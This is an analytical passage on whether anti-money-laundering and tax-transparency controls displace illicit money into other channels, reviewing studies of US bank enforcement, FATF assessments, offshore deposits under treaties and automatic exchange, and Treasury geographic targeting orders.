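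### Small banks, large banks and drug-trafficking counties

American authorities tightened domestic enforcement in 2012. In November, First Bank of Delaware lost its charter because of its failures, and in December HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over laundering charges, equal to 8.7% of its 2011 pre-tax profits. About half of enforcement actions against banks included a fine from 2002 to 2011, compared with about 90% from 2012 to 2015.

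Large banks hired thousands of compliance staff. Compliance was harder for small banks to afford, because much of the cost of a monitoring system is the same whether a bank has ten branches or a thousand. Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, in *The Weight of Compliance*, cite an industry survey that put the cost at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones. They compared high-intensity drug trafficking areas with other counties, reasoning that banks in the trafficking areas have more suspicious customers to check.

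Small banks reduced their presence in the drug-trafficking counties and large banks expanded, while the total number of branches stayed about the same. Large banks also made 14% more loans to small firms under one federal programme, roughly replacing the lending that small banks had withdrawn.

If a small bank closed a launderer's account, he could open another at a large bank nearby, changing banks without changing channel. The study can't show how often this happened, because the records of branches and loans don't distinguish launderers from other customers. It does show that the banking system in these counties kept its capacity, so a lack of branches would not have stopped him.

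The large bank might not serve him. Ağca and colleagues note that large banks tend to have better systems for checking customers, which would make the switch difficult. They also suggest that large banks could instead take on riskier customers, because prosecutors hesitate to charge large banks. In 2013 Eric Holder, then attorney general, told senators that the possible effect on the economy made such cases difficult to bring.

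The study bears more directly on the Caribbean results. Small businesses multiplied in the drug-trafficking counties after 2012, as they had in offshore-linked counties after 2009, but Ağca and colleagues attribute the growth to better lending. Large banks may have been quicker to approve loans backed by collateral or by the government, and some of the small banks that withdrew may have been poor lenders. The researchers found no evidence that cash-intensive businesses, the kind most useful to launderers, were driving the growth. Employment, wages and house prices also rose, especially house prices in poorer neighbourhoods, and better access to credit could explain all of these increases.

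The two studies also overlap in time, because the business data of Colella and colleagues run to 2015. Their estimated effect was about 0.25% per unit of exposure in the first two years after the reforms and about 0.6% after that. Much of the effect therefore comes from years when the change in American banking could have contributed, although the change can't explain the effect in the first two years. It also wouldn't raise the estimate for drug-trafficking areas if it affected all of them equally, since that estimate comes from comparing counties there with more and fewer offshore links. It could raise the estimate if large banks expanded most in the big, well-connected cities. Repeating the offshore comparison on the years before 2012, while accounting for each county's mix of banks, would help to separate the two explanations.

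### Trade after a FATF assessment

If launderers who lose access to banks turn to false invoices, trade in the goods they prefer to use should change when a country tightens its rules. Lee and colleagues compared countries before and after FATF assessments. FATF assesses each country about once every ten years and sets the order at the start of each round. The researchers found that a country's place in the order depended mainly on its place in the previous round, and found no link with its wealth or trade. Governments also make most of their reforms during the three-year assessment period, when over 85% of the improvement in grades occurs. An assessment therefore pushes a country to tighten its rules at a fairly arbitrary time.

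The researchers compared each country that FATF assessed with five others that had similar income, population and earlier grades but were not assessed in the surrounding years. Over the four years after an assessment, trade fell by an average of 3.7% relative to the comparison countries. The fall appeared slowly and reached about 10% in the third and fourth years. In the newest version of the study, Lee and colleagues report that it occurred mainly in types of goods susceptible to trade-based laundering.

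The fall in recorded trade counts against a simple shift from banks into trade, but less decisively than it seems, because recorded exports also fall when exporters stop overbilling. For example, an exporter might ship furniture worth $100,000 and bill an accomplice abroad for $150,000. The accomplice pays with drug money, and the extra $50,000 arrives in the exporter's country looking like revenue from furniture. If customs officers or banks stop the overbilling, recorded exports fall by $50,000 although the same furniture crosses the border. Lee and colleagues found that exports fell more than imports, as one would expect if the new rules reduced overbilling.

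Underbilling, by contrast, lowers the recorded value of exports. Yasmeen, the New York hawala broker, billed only $15,000 for telephone equipment worth $20,000. If more brokers did the same, recorded exports would fall while trade-based laundering increased. A fall in the recorded value of trade is therefore good evidence against a shift into overbilled exports, but not against a shift into underbilled ones.

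Researchers can also look for false invoices by comparing the exporting country's record of a shipment with the importing country's. If Yasmeen declares $15,000 in New York and Pakistani customs officers value the equipment at $20,000, the gap reveals the fraud, and it would do so whether the invoice was too low or too high. Bensassi and Raz (2025) used such gaps to study 16 countries in eastern and southern Africa. They found that adopting FATF's 2012 recommendations was associated with a 15.3% reduction in trade-related fraud, with the greatest reduction in countries with capable governments and little corruption. The method misses traders who show the same false invoice at both ends, and honest mistakes also produce gaps. Still, the finding supports the view that laundering through trade shrank, or at least didn't grow enough to replace what the new rules blocked elsewhere.

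Some of the lost trade was probably lawful. Banks trying to avoid trade-based laundering will be most suspicious of the goods launderers prefer, so honest dealers in those goods may face slower payments or lose their bank. Lee and colleagues found that trade fell less with partners whose rules were stricter than the assessed country's own. They take this as a sign that similar rules reduce paperwork and delay, which are problems for honest traders. Examining prices and quantities separately would help, because lower prices on unchanged quantities would suggest less overbilling, while smaller quantities would suggest that real trade had stopped.

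Foreign direct investment, meaning money that foreigners put into businesses they own or help to control, rose by about 8%. The researchers think that stronger rules made the countries more attractive to investors. But criminals also use such investment to bring money back as apparently lawful wealth, so part of the increase could be displacement into front companies. The totals don't separate the two kinds of investment.

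The 37% increase in detected laundering cases is also ambiguous. It may mean that the rules have made laundering riskier, even if launderers continue. But FATF grades countries partly on how well they enforce their rules, so a government under assessment has a good reason to open more cases, including minor ones.

The absence of a measured effect on trafficking and fraud is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that stricter rules could both deter crime and help police discover more of it, leaving the recorded number unchanged. The crime data are also poor, and four years may be too short for criminals to adjust. If crime did stay the same, criminals kept earning as much dirty money as before. Estimates of the share of illicit money that authorities intercept or confiscate range from 0.1% to 1.1%, so most of the money that the rules kept out of one channel would then have gone into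 another or piled up as cash.

### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

Three of the studies found that the tightened channel shrank. The Caribbean lost offshore links, Colombian banks lost deposits, and trade in suspect goods fell. The fourth found that small banks withdrew, but bank branches as a whole did not. The effects also took time. Offshore links kept falling for years, Colombian deposits responded after a year and a half, and trade fell most in the third and fourth years. In the two-channel model, a criminal with a good alternative suffers most in the first year, while he arranges the switch, but in these records the controls were slow to take effect, which would have given an alert criminal time to prepare.

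The comparisons give conflicting results for small businesses. The number of small businesses rose in American counties with offshore links, and some of them were apparently front companies. It also rose in drug-trafficking counties after 2012, but launderers apparently did not contribute to that increase. In Colombia the number fell in municipalities outside the trafficking areas, where firms had lost their credit, so the decline is not evidence about front companies in the trafficking areas.

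The difference between the two American studies may be due to where the authorities applied pressure. The owner of a front company has to deposit its takings somewhere. The Caribbean reforms did not change American banks, so a criminal could still open a car wash in Florida and bank the cash. After 2012, American banks were more cautious about such deposits, which made a front company a worse alternative. However, this explanation does not easily account for the extra businesses in offshore-linked counties, which did not disappear after 2012. Criminals may have kept the fronts they already had, or many of the businesses may never have been fronts.

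The trade results may differ from the Caribbean ones for a similar reason. FATF's assessors examine a country's whole system, including its banks, company registers and police, so a launderer could find several channels harder to use at once. The Caribbean reforms made one group of channels more expensive for Americans but did not affect the alternatives in the United States. Displacement should be greater when only some channels are tightened, and the evidence for it is stronger in the Caribbean case, but no study has yet directly compared narrow and broad tightening.

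## Offshore wealth after the end of bank secrecy

Two reforms of offshore banking allow a rough comparison of narrow and broad tightening. From 2009, tax havens signed treaties with one country at a time, promising to share information about bank accounts. From 2017, about a hundred countries began sending each other account data automatically. Governments aimed both reforms at tax evaders, but the effects are better documented than those of most controls on illicit money. Central banks record how much the residents of each country hold in banks abroad, so researchers can track the dollar amounts that move from one haven to another.

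### Treaties signed one pair at a time

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 information-sharing treaties. By the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300, but almost a third were with other havens and did not help the countries losing tax. A treaty let French officials ask Switzerland about a particular French taxpayer, but only if they already had good grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

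*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) describes the case of one of the richest people in France, who had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts when France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009. Her wealth manager was secretly recorded suggesting that she move the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers reported on the recordings.

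To find out how common this was, the two economists obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects central banks' figures. The data cover deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositor's country. For each pair of countries, such as French deposits in Switzerland, they estimated

log(deposits) = pair effect + quarter effect + β × treaty

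where "treaty" is 1 once the two countries have a treaty and 0 before. As in the comparisons of American counties, the quarter effect removes shocks common to every place, and the pair effect removes lasting features such as distance. That leaves β as the change associated with the treaty, which was a fall of about 11%. Multinational companies own some of the deposits and had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned half, as the economists think likely, evaders' deposits fell by about 22%. Most hidden money therefore stayed where it was, perhaps because its owners thought they were unlikely to be caught.

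The money that left a haven seems mostly to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2% in havens without a French treaty, and had no measurable effect in havens with one. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the international standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. A general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the shift, because deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to treaties.

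These results allow a rough estimate of the displacement share. Suppose French residents have $100 million in havens, of which $10 million is in a haven that signs a treaty with France. In the estimate that weights havens by size, the signing haven loses about 14% of its French deposits, or $1.4 million. The others gain about 1.2% on their $90 million, or $1.1 million, so the displacement share is about 0.8. The true share could be quite different, because the estimated gain just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

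Evaders could also have left their money in place and started to declare it, which deposit data would not show. Swiss tax records suggest that few did. EU residents declared only 10% to 20% of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and that share rose no faster among residents of countries that had signed a treaty.

### Automatic exchange

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD drew up in 2014, banks and other financial firms must identify the foreign owners of their accounts. Every year, whether or not anyone suspects the owners of wrongdoing, the firms report balances, interest, dividends and the proceeds of sales to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the owner's country. The United States has not joined and runs its own system under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report on their American customers.

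Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, compared havens with other countries using deposit data for 2014 to 2017. They found that automatic exchange reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.5%, almost exactly as much as a treaty did. But a treaty affected only one pair of countries, and much of the money moved to other havens, while automatic exchange applied to nearly all havens at once. The data also end before Switzerland and most other large financial centres sent their first reports in 2018, so they mainly show what people did in anticipation.

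Deposit data can't show whether money that left a haven returned to its owner's country. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) could answer this for Denmark in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* because the Danish tax authority let them match about 650,000 foreign account reports a year with its records of people's income, wealth and bank transfers. The reports omit anyone who closed a Swiss account before reporting began, so the researchers looked at transfers into Denmark. They compared transfers from people's own haven accounts with payments from other people's haven accounts, such as wages and fees, which the reform gave nobody a reason to change.

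From 2005 to 2012, transfers from people's own accounts followed the same trend as the other kind of transfer. After governments announced the reform in 2013, they rose by 150% relative to the other kind. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1% of taxpayers. Each dollar transferred added about a dollar to the wealth on record with the Danish authorities, as one would expect if the money had been hidden before.

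Boas and colleagues estimate that owners repatriated about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began to declare another 20%. A random audit experiment suggested that the authorities could recover tax on a further 10% by checking more of the people whose tax returns did not match their bank reports. The study's main result, a 70% fall in hidden offshore wealth, is the sum of these three figures. But the last 10% was still undeclared, so owners themselves stopped hiding closer to 60%.

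Denmark's well-funded tax authority may make it unusual. But the same banks send the same kind of report to more than a hundred countries, and Boas and colleagues point to newer studies of France, South Africa and Colombia that also found large improvements. Countries that can't process the reports will probably gain less, as the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* cautions. Some poor countries receive no reports because a country must be able to send data to get any.

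### How far hidden wealth fell

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that households held about $13 trillion of financial wealth in offshore centres in 2023, roughly 10% of world output and much the same share as in 2001. The estimate adds up holdings that one country records as foreign-owned but no country records as assets. For example, if a Frenchwoman holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record that a foreigner owns them, but neither French nor Swiss statisticians record them as an asset.

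Offshore wealth is lawful if the owner declares it, so a stable total doesn't mean the reforms failed. The best available estimate, from *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023), is that 27% of offshore financial wealth escaped tax in 2022, compared with 90% to 95% before the reforms. Hidden wealth fell from more than 9% of world output to about 3%.

This global figure depends heavily on Danish data. When Danes moved money to or from accounts they owned abroad, the foreign bank sent no report in about 30% of cases. Alstadsæter and colleagues assume that banks everywhere miss the same proportion of wealth and that 90% of what they miss goes untaxed, which gives 27%. Other assumptions give 15% to 37%. A separate comparison supports the upper part of that range. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) finds that the wealth havens report is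 about 40% less than researchers estimate they hold. If 90% of the missing wealth were untaxed, the hidden share of wealth in havens would be 36%.

### The gaps that remained

The United States was the largest gap in automatic exchange. Casi and colleagues found that it became an attractive place for cross-border deposits after other countries adopted the system. American banks have weaker duties than banks under the common standard to identify the people behind a company. Faye and colleagues estimate that the American share of the world's offshore wealth rose from 2% in 2001 to 10% in 2023, but the increase began before the reform and includes lawful investment. In Argentina's 2016 amnesty, 45% of the foreign bank deposits disclosed were in the United States. Automatic exchange had not yet begun, so Argentines may have chosen American banks for other reasons.

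Account holders could also avoid the new reporting by buying assets it didn't cover. Someone who sells shares in a Swiss account and buys a London flat through an offshore company no longer has a financial asset for a bank to report. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025), in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, studied official records of British property purchases by foreign companies and found that offshore investors did replace financial assets with property. An earlier version, *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?* (2022), found that purchases increased from companies in the havens most exposed to the new reporting. A London property boom alone should have attracted buyers from the less exposed havens too.

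Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. This 9% is the displacement share for British property alone. Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest that, when property in other countries is included, about a quarter of the offshore wealth once held in financial assets may have become property.

The estimate that hidden wealth fell by about two-thirds covers only financial assets. If a quarter of the original offshore wealth had moved into property and all of that property went untaxed, it would add about 2.5% of world output to the 3.2% still hidden in financial accounts, and total hidden wealth would have fallen by only about 40%. This is a pessimistic case, because some owners declare their foreign property. A shift of a quarter is also hard to reconcile with the stable total of offshore financial wealth,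 unless new money or rising share prices offset the outflow.

Other people kept their financial assets but changed what the bank knew about them. A customer can tell the bank that a company that only holds his investments is an active business, and the bank then doesn't have to identify the company's owner. Parrinello also describes leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. For 81% of the wealth of residents of participating countries, the bank left the reporting to trusts, funds and small investment firms, some of which the customers themselves controlled. Other customers bought a second citizenship so that the bank might report them to the wrong country. After countries began selling citizenship, deposits in tax havens registered to those countries rose by about 50%.

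Governments are now trying to close some of these gaps. By January 2026, 75 countries had agreed to exchange data on cryptocurrency and 50 to exchange data on property, with the first exchanges expected in 2028. People who bought property to avoid bank reporting have thus been able to do so for more than a decade, and anyone who wants to move their wealth again has two years before the exchanges begin.

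### Coverage and strength

The 2009 treaties moved money between havens and brought little of it home, while automatic exchange led many owners to stop hiding it. Wider coverage alone can't be credited with the difference, because automatic exchange was also a much stronger control. Even if the treaties had covered every haven, tax officials would still have needed a reason to suspect each taxpayer.

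The best evidence that coverage matters comes from comparing havens during the treaty period, when the control was equally strong everywhere. Deposits grew only in havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single agreement covering all havens would work better than a series of treaties, and Denmark's experience fits that prediction. Strength seems to matter too. Parrinello cites research finding that strict enforcement in havens increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. A haven that joins the system but does not check its banks may therefore be nearly as useful to an evader as one that stays out.

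### Money that its owners cannot declare

In Denmark, most of the fall in hidden wealth came from people who brought their money home or declared it. Like the dentist with undeclared fees, they could come clean without giving up their income. An amnesty in 2012 and 2013 let Danish evaders avoid criminal charges and capped their penalties at 60% of the tax they had evaded. By contrast, a drug trafficker who declares $1 million in a Swiss account will have to explain where it came from.

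The displacement share for drug money under automatic exchange is probably higher than for untaxed income, though nobody has measured it. The treaty results should apply better to drug money, because a trafficker can move a deposit from Guernsey to Cyprus as easily as a tax evader can. Both can also use property and American shell companies. *The End of Londongrad* (2025) notes that property deals rarely face the same scrutiny as financial ones. But automatic exchange may worry traffickers less than evaders, since the rules restrict the data to tax purposes and the police may never see it.

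These studies also concern wealth that is already in the financial system. A London flat is of little use to a trafficker whose money is in banknotes until somebody has banked the cash, or to a terrorist group that pays its fighters in cash until somebody has sold the flat.

Sanctions provide a closer parallel, because a sanctioned person can't escape them by paying tax. Faye and colleagues found that the Russian share of one kind of Swiss deposit fell by two percentage points between 2015 and 2022, while the share registered to Cyprus rose by two points. They suspect that Russian owners put the money in the names of Cypriot companies or acquired Cypriot passports. If so, the money stayed in Swiss banks and only the registered ownership changed. The close match between the fall and the rise is suggestive, but the data do not identify the people behind the Cypriot deposits.

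### From London to Dubai and Hong Kong

Pillay summarises research led by Dan Haberly, which found that sanctioned networks are shifting from London towards Dubai and Hong Kong. Haberly's team collected information on more than 10,000 people, companies and other entities under American sanctions, including their links to each other and the firms that provided their financial services. To study corruption, the team used American prosecutions for bribing foreign officials from 1978 to 2023 and recorded which other countries the money or companies passed through. It also compiled 23 measures of financial regulation for 70 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2020 to compare changes in the networks with changes in the rules.

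Dubai and Hong Kong offer sanctioned networks English-style commercial law and Western financial services outside the political reach of Western governments. Corrupt officials' networks stayed mostly in the West, although the United States replaced Switzerland as the main banking centre in the bribery cases. One likely reason for the difference is that a corrupt minister who is not on a sanctions list can still use a London bank if he passes its checks, while a sanctioned oil trader cannot use one even if his paperwork is in order. Western sanctions work somewhat like the treaties of 2009, closing some financial centres to sanctioned people and leaving others open.

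The evidence covers networks rather than amounts of money, so it cannot be used to calculate a displacement share. It also depends on whom American officials choose to pursue. If they sanctioned more traders who had always worked from Dubai, the centre of the recorded networks would move towards Dubai even if nobody had left London. The bribery cases have a similar bias, because American prosecutors mostly pursue companies with some connection to the United States, which could exaggerate the role of American banks. Following the same networks before and after each sanction would be a better test than comparing networks sanctioned in different periods.

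Faye and colleagues estimate that the share of the world's offshore wealth held in Britain rose from 8% in 2001 to 20% in 2023, so London has not lost offshore business in general. Hong Kong's share rose from 4% to 20%, but much of that may reflect the growth of Asian fortunes, and the United Arab Emirates still had only about 2%. In *Illicit financial flows*, Barrington and Pillay call the movement from London a "partial migration". That description applies to sanctioned networks and is little guide to the much larger sums that other foreigners keep in London.

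## Before-and-after records of crackdowns on cash and money transmitters

Unlike people whose money is already in Swiss or Hong Kong bank accounts, drug dealers start with banknotes, and by the 1990s they had largely lost direct access to American banks. Many turned to money transmitters, shops that take cash over the counter and arrange for someone abroad to receive it. The US Treasury has since used geographic targeting orders to tighten this channel in one city, or along one border, at a time. The evidence on these orders comes mostly from comparing records before and after, without similar places for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of an order from other changes at the same time.

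### The New York order of 1996

In the mid-1990s, more than 300 money transmitters' shops operated within a few blocks of each other in Jackson Heights, Queens. Investigators concluded that Colombia's Cali cartel was using shops like these to send drug money home. The fullest account of the crackdown is the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services' *Use by the Department of the Treasury of the Geographic Targeting Order* (1997), a hearing record with testimony from Treasury, Justice Department and New York police officials.

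From 7 August 1996, the Treasury required 12 licensed transmitters in the New York area, and the 1,600 shops acting as their agents, to report every cash transfer to Colombia of $750 or more. Senders of these amounts also had to show photo identification, whereas before they could send up to $3,000 anonymously. In October, the Treasury widened the order to 22 transmitters and about 3,500 agents, which are the figures usually quoted. This chronology comes from *Treasury Anti-Money Laundering Regulations* (1997) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects reports from banks and transmitters.

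Officials chose $750 because lawful customers usually sent between $200 and $500. They chose Colombia because the amounts going there looked far too large. The original 12 transmitters sent about $800 million a year to Colombia, out of $1.2 billion to Latin America. Officials told Congress that each Colombian household in New York would have had to send about $50,000 a year to account for the money. The $800 million comes to only about $31,000 for each of the city's 25,521 Colombian households, but that is still more than their median income of $27,000.

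In *Remarks of Secretary Rubin*, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the transmitters had been wiring "as much as $800 million in drug profits" to Colombia. But at the hearing, Raymond Kelly, the Treasury official who issued the order, gave $800 million as the total for all transfers to Colombia. His generous estimate of genuine family remittances was roughly $80 million, which would leave $720 million in drug money.

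### How far the transfers fell

The officials gave Congress three different measures of the fall.

| What they counted | Fall |
|---|---|
| All transfers to Colombia by the targeted transmitters | About 30% |
| Transfers to Colombia by transmitters that had done most of their business there | 70–80% |
| Transfers above $750 by three large transmitters | 96.8%, from $67.5 million to $2.1 million |

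The 96.8% fall is the largest but the least informative, because customers could avoid a report by sending less than $750. Someone who split $3,000 into five transfers of $600 would drop out of the last row of the table while still using the channel. Investigators searched 22 transmitters on suspicion of splitting transfers.

The fall of 30% is hard to reconcile with Rubin's claim that the flow of drug money had "virtually dried up". A 30% fall from $800 million a year is $240 million. If drug money made up $720 million of the total, at least two-thirds of it was still going through the transmitters. If drug money had stopped, there must have been far less of it than officials thought. Kelly called the 30% figure conservative and conceded that the numbers were not exact.

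Other evidence suggests that the transmitters did lose a good deal of criminal business. The fee for sending money to Colombia dropped from 7% to 5%, as one would expect if some of their best customers had left. Several transmitters stopped serving Colombia, and one closed.

FinCEN also reported that transfers to Colombia fell at transmitters the order did not cover, an example of diffusion of benefits. It inferred that a few senior money brokers controlled much of the cartel's cash and had told their people to stop using transmitters altogether. The brokers may also have expected the Treasury to add transmitters to the order, as it did in October.

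### Cash seizures as a sign of success

Kelly believed that most of the missing money had left New York as cash. He thought some of it went to transmitters in other East Coast cities and smugglers took the rest out of the country. Robert Litt of the Justice Department testified that transfers to Colombia had also declined outside the New York area, so transmitters elsewhere probably did not absorb all the missing money. The New York police saw more use of money orders, traveller's cheques and bank accounts that took many small deposits. They also saw more drug dollars going to brokers who sold them to Colombian importers.

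Seizures of cash leaving the country rose sharply. FinCEN's December 1996 press release, *Treasury Acts Against Flow of Dirty Money to Colombia*, gives a total of $29 million. By early February 1997, six months after the order began, the total had passed $50 million, about four times the usual amount in earlier years. That implies a usual amount of about $12.5 million per half-year, and about $37.5 million in extra seizures. A later FinCEN release, *Treasury Cracks Down on Remittances to Dominican Republic*, refers to a "400% increase" without giving a baseline. This is probably the same comparison stated loosely, since four times the usual amount is a 300% increase.

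The figures for individual airports are less reliable. According to the December release, seizures at John F. Kennedy Airport in the first half of the order were nine times those of the same period in 1995. Three months later, the New York police told Congress that seizures there had risen by 40%. The two figures may cover different months, and a few large finds can greatly change such totals. In one week, customs officers in Miami found about $15 million hidden in gutted appliances, almost a third of the six-month total for all locations.

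Officials had planned for displacement and counted it as part of their success. Litt testified that they knew launderers would quickly learn to avoid the targeted transmitters and move the cash by car, plane or boat. They therefore increased searches at airports and the border in advance, and watched places where they knew traffickers repacked cash. The subcommittee's chairman, Spencer Bachus, said that more smuggling was good because it was riskier for the cartels. On this view, the order could work even if the displacement share was close to 1, provided that the substitution cost was high.

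The officials' figures allow a rough estimate of what smuggling cost the traffickers. If transfers fell by 30%, about $120 million left the transmitters in six months. If all $37.5 million of the extra seizures came from that money, the traffickers lost 31% of what they moved, compared with the 7% they had paid in fees. But if nearly all the drug money left, as Rubin implied, the amount was about $360 million and the loss only 10%. Investigators could trace only $17.3 million of the cash seized in Miami to New York, about 5% of $360 million. At that rate, smuggling might have cost the cartel little more than the transmitters had, even after paying the couriers.

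The calculation also does not account for officers searching harder than before. The New York police added a fourth team to the unit that worked with customs officers at the airports. Some of the extra $37.5 million was therefore probably cash that traffickers would have smuggled anyway.

Nobody measured how much cash got through. Bachus noted that customs officers examined only about one outbound shipment in 100, although good intelligence could help them choose which to examine. Comparing seizures per search before and after the order would have been more informative than comparing total seizures. Kelly was unable to say how much the order had reduced the drug trade.

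In September 1997 the Treasury issued similar orders for transfers to the Dominican Republic, covering 15 transmitters in New York and five in Puerto Rico. It also proposed a permanent national rule with the same $750 threshold, but the ordinary threshold for reporting cash remained $10,000. The Colombian order, which *The Geographic Targeting Order* (Ramasastry 1998) called a "major victory", expired that year. A trafficker who had put up with the cost of smuggling for a year could then try the transmitters again.

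### Mexico's limits on dollar deposits

Smuggling cash out of the United States is useful only if someone abroad will take it. For years traffickers could carry dollars to Mexico and deposit them in a bank there. The bank would send the notes back to the United States together with dollars from tourists and other lawful customers. In 2010 Mexico restricted cash deposits in dollars, making this much harder.

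FinCEN reported in 2014 that the restrictions had increased the amount of cash coming back from Mexico by other routes. Armoured-car companies and couriers were bringing it north to deposit in American banks, often without declaring it properly at the border. Some of this money had presumably crossed the border twice, so officers had two chances to find it. In August 2014 FinCEN ordered armoured-car companies at two crossings near San Diego to report their cash shipments in more detail.

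This is fairly direct evidence of displacement, because the cash reappeared in the neighbouring country's records. But FinCEN gave no amounts, and it relied partly on bank reports, which are a weak measure of laundering. Data on the notes that Mexican banks send back would not show what share of the illicit cash was displaced either. A fall in those shipments would show that the banks were taking fewer dollars, but some of the missing dollars would belong to shopkeepers and tourists, and the data would not show where the rest went.

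A trafficker could also avoid Mexican banks by leaving his dollars in the United States, either in a funnel account or by spending them on goods for export. In Los Angeles, clothing wholesalers took drug cash as payment for goods and shipped them to Mexico, where buyers paid in pesos that went to the traffickers. But the New York police had described much the same method to Congress in 1997, with Colombian importers as the buyers, so its use in Los Angeles doesn't prove that the Mexican limits drove traffickers to it.

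### How Mexican and Chinese controls created matching needs

The older peso trade depended on importers who wanted dollars in the United States and could pay for them in Colombia. They bought drug dollars below the official rate and avoided Colombian tariffs and taxes. China's limit on sending money abroad created another large group of people who wanted dollars in the United States and could pay for them elsewhere.

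Suppose a trafficker has $200,000 in cash in Chicago and wants pesos in Mexico. A man in Shanghai wants $200,000 to buy a flat in California. Leaving out fees, and assuming that a dollar is worth 18 pesos or 7 renminbi, a broker could serve both of them as follows:

1. The trafficker's courier hands the $200,000 to the broker in Chicago.
2. The broker's partner in Mexico pays the cartel 3.6 million pesos.
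3. The broker gives the dollars to the Shanghai buyer's agent in the United States. The buyer transfers 1.4 million renminbi to the broker's account in China.
4. The broker sells the renminbi to a Mexican importer who owes money to a Chinese factory. The importer pays 3.6 million pesos to the partner in Mexico.

Everyone now has the currency he wanted and, as with hawala, no money has crossed a border.

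Mexico's limits on banks taking dollars and China's limits on residents sending money abroad each make the other easier to evade. Traffickers would have less need of Chinese brokers if Mexican banks still took dollars freely, and the brokers would have fewer buyers for drug dollars if Chinese residents could send as much as they liked. But traffickers might have switched to these brokers even without the Mexican limits, because the brokers earn enough from their Chinese customers to charge traffickers very little. The growth of these networks is therefore a poor measure of how much money the limits displaced from Mexican banks.

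The Treasury's 2025 figure of $312 billion in suspicious transactions over five years shows that the networks have become very large, but it overstates how much cartel money they handle. It averages about $62 billion a year, or roughly 45% of the estimated American market for illegal drugs, and cartels receive only part of what users pay. Much of the $312 billion probably came from other sources or was reported by more than one bank.

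The networks are also hard to detect because an American bank may see the buyer's deposit but not the payment in Shanghai or the pesos in Mexico. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, John Cassara, a former Treasury official, complained that such matching transactions leave no ordinary payment trail. He said a criminal has to be very stupid or very unlucky to be convicted of laundering in the United States (PYMNTS, *AML Debate Shifts to Focus on Hidden Networks*, 2026).

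### The Los Angeles Fashion District

In October 2014, the Treasury issued an order targeting the exchange of goods for drug money in the Los Angeles Fashion District, which had more than 2,000 businesses. For 180 days, nearly all of them had to report cash receipts of $3,000 or more, according to *L.A. Fashion District businesses ordered to report more cash transactions* (2014), a statement by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The order covered clothing and textile shops, travel agencies, perfume and flower shops, and any store with "import" or "export" in its name.

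A month before the order, more than 1,000 officers raided the district and seized over $90 million in cash. The raid is strong evidence that drug money was reaching the district, but it can't be counted as a result of the order. It also makes any later fall in cash sales hard to interpret, because a wholesaler who refused cash in November might have been reacting to the new reports or to the arrests nearby.

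Under the order, wholesalers in other cities could still take the same cash without filing the extra reports. In April 2015 FinCEN imposed a similar order on electronics exporters near Miami. From 2016 it also required title insurance companies to report cash purchases of luxury homes in Miami and Manhattan, and it has repeatedly renewed and extended that order. Each extension leaves launderers with fewer alternatives, but they also learn from it which businesses to avoid.

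### The south-west border orders of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 FinCEN again targeted money transmitters, this time along the Mexican border. It has issued four orders so far, which also apply to shops that change currency or cash cheques.

| Period | Cash transactions to report | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | Over $200 | 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 or more | More of Texas, and parts of Arizona |
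| March to September 2026 | $1,000 or more | Parts of New Mexico and more of Arizona added |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 or more | Texas and New Mexico only |

The first order was easier to avoid than the New York one and more burdensome for lawful customers. The New York threshold was well above an ordinary remittance, whereas the average remittance to Mexico in 2024, $393, was almost twice the first order's threshold. One San Diego shop, Novedades y Servicios, estimated that the order applied to at least 99% of its transactions, although it had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. *Treasury Department Surveillance at the Southern Border Faces Fourth Amendment Challenges* (Akintola, 2025) describes how the Valuta Corporation in El Paso filed more than 53 reports a day, at about 20 minutes each. The company stopped offering one transfer service for about a month to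 keep up.

FinCEN also published the order, with a list of the ZIP codes, a month before it took effect. Such orders are normally confidential because, as the Treasury explained in 1989, criminals who know where the extra reporting applies "merely will move on to another non-targeted branch." The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026) quotes this remark and reports that, during the week the order was in force there, the San Diego shop lost 50–60% of the customers to whom its owner explained the new rules. Several said they would go to shops outside the listed ZIP codes, and one such shop had telephoned a customer to invite him. The nearest alternative was a five-minute drive away.

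The shop was suing the government and had reason to stress its losses, although other covered businesses reported similar ones. Most of the customers who left were probably cashing pay cheques or supporting relatives, so their departure doesn't measure how much drug money was displaced. But it shows that switching was easy, and a cartel's courier could have made the same five-minute drive. Former officials predicted that illicit funds would move to other ZIP codes in *FinCEN's Latest GTO Will Rechannel Illicit Funds Through New ZIP Codes* (2025), published a week before the order took effect.

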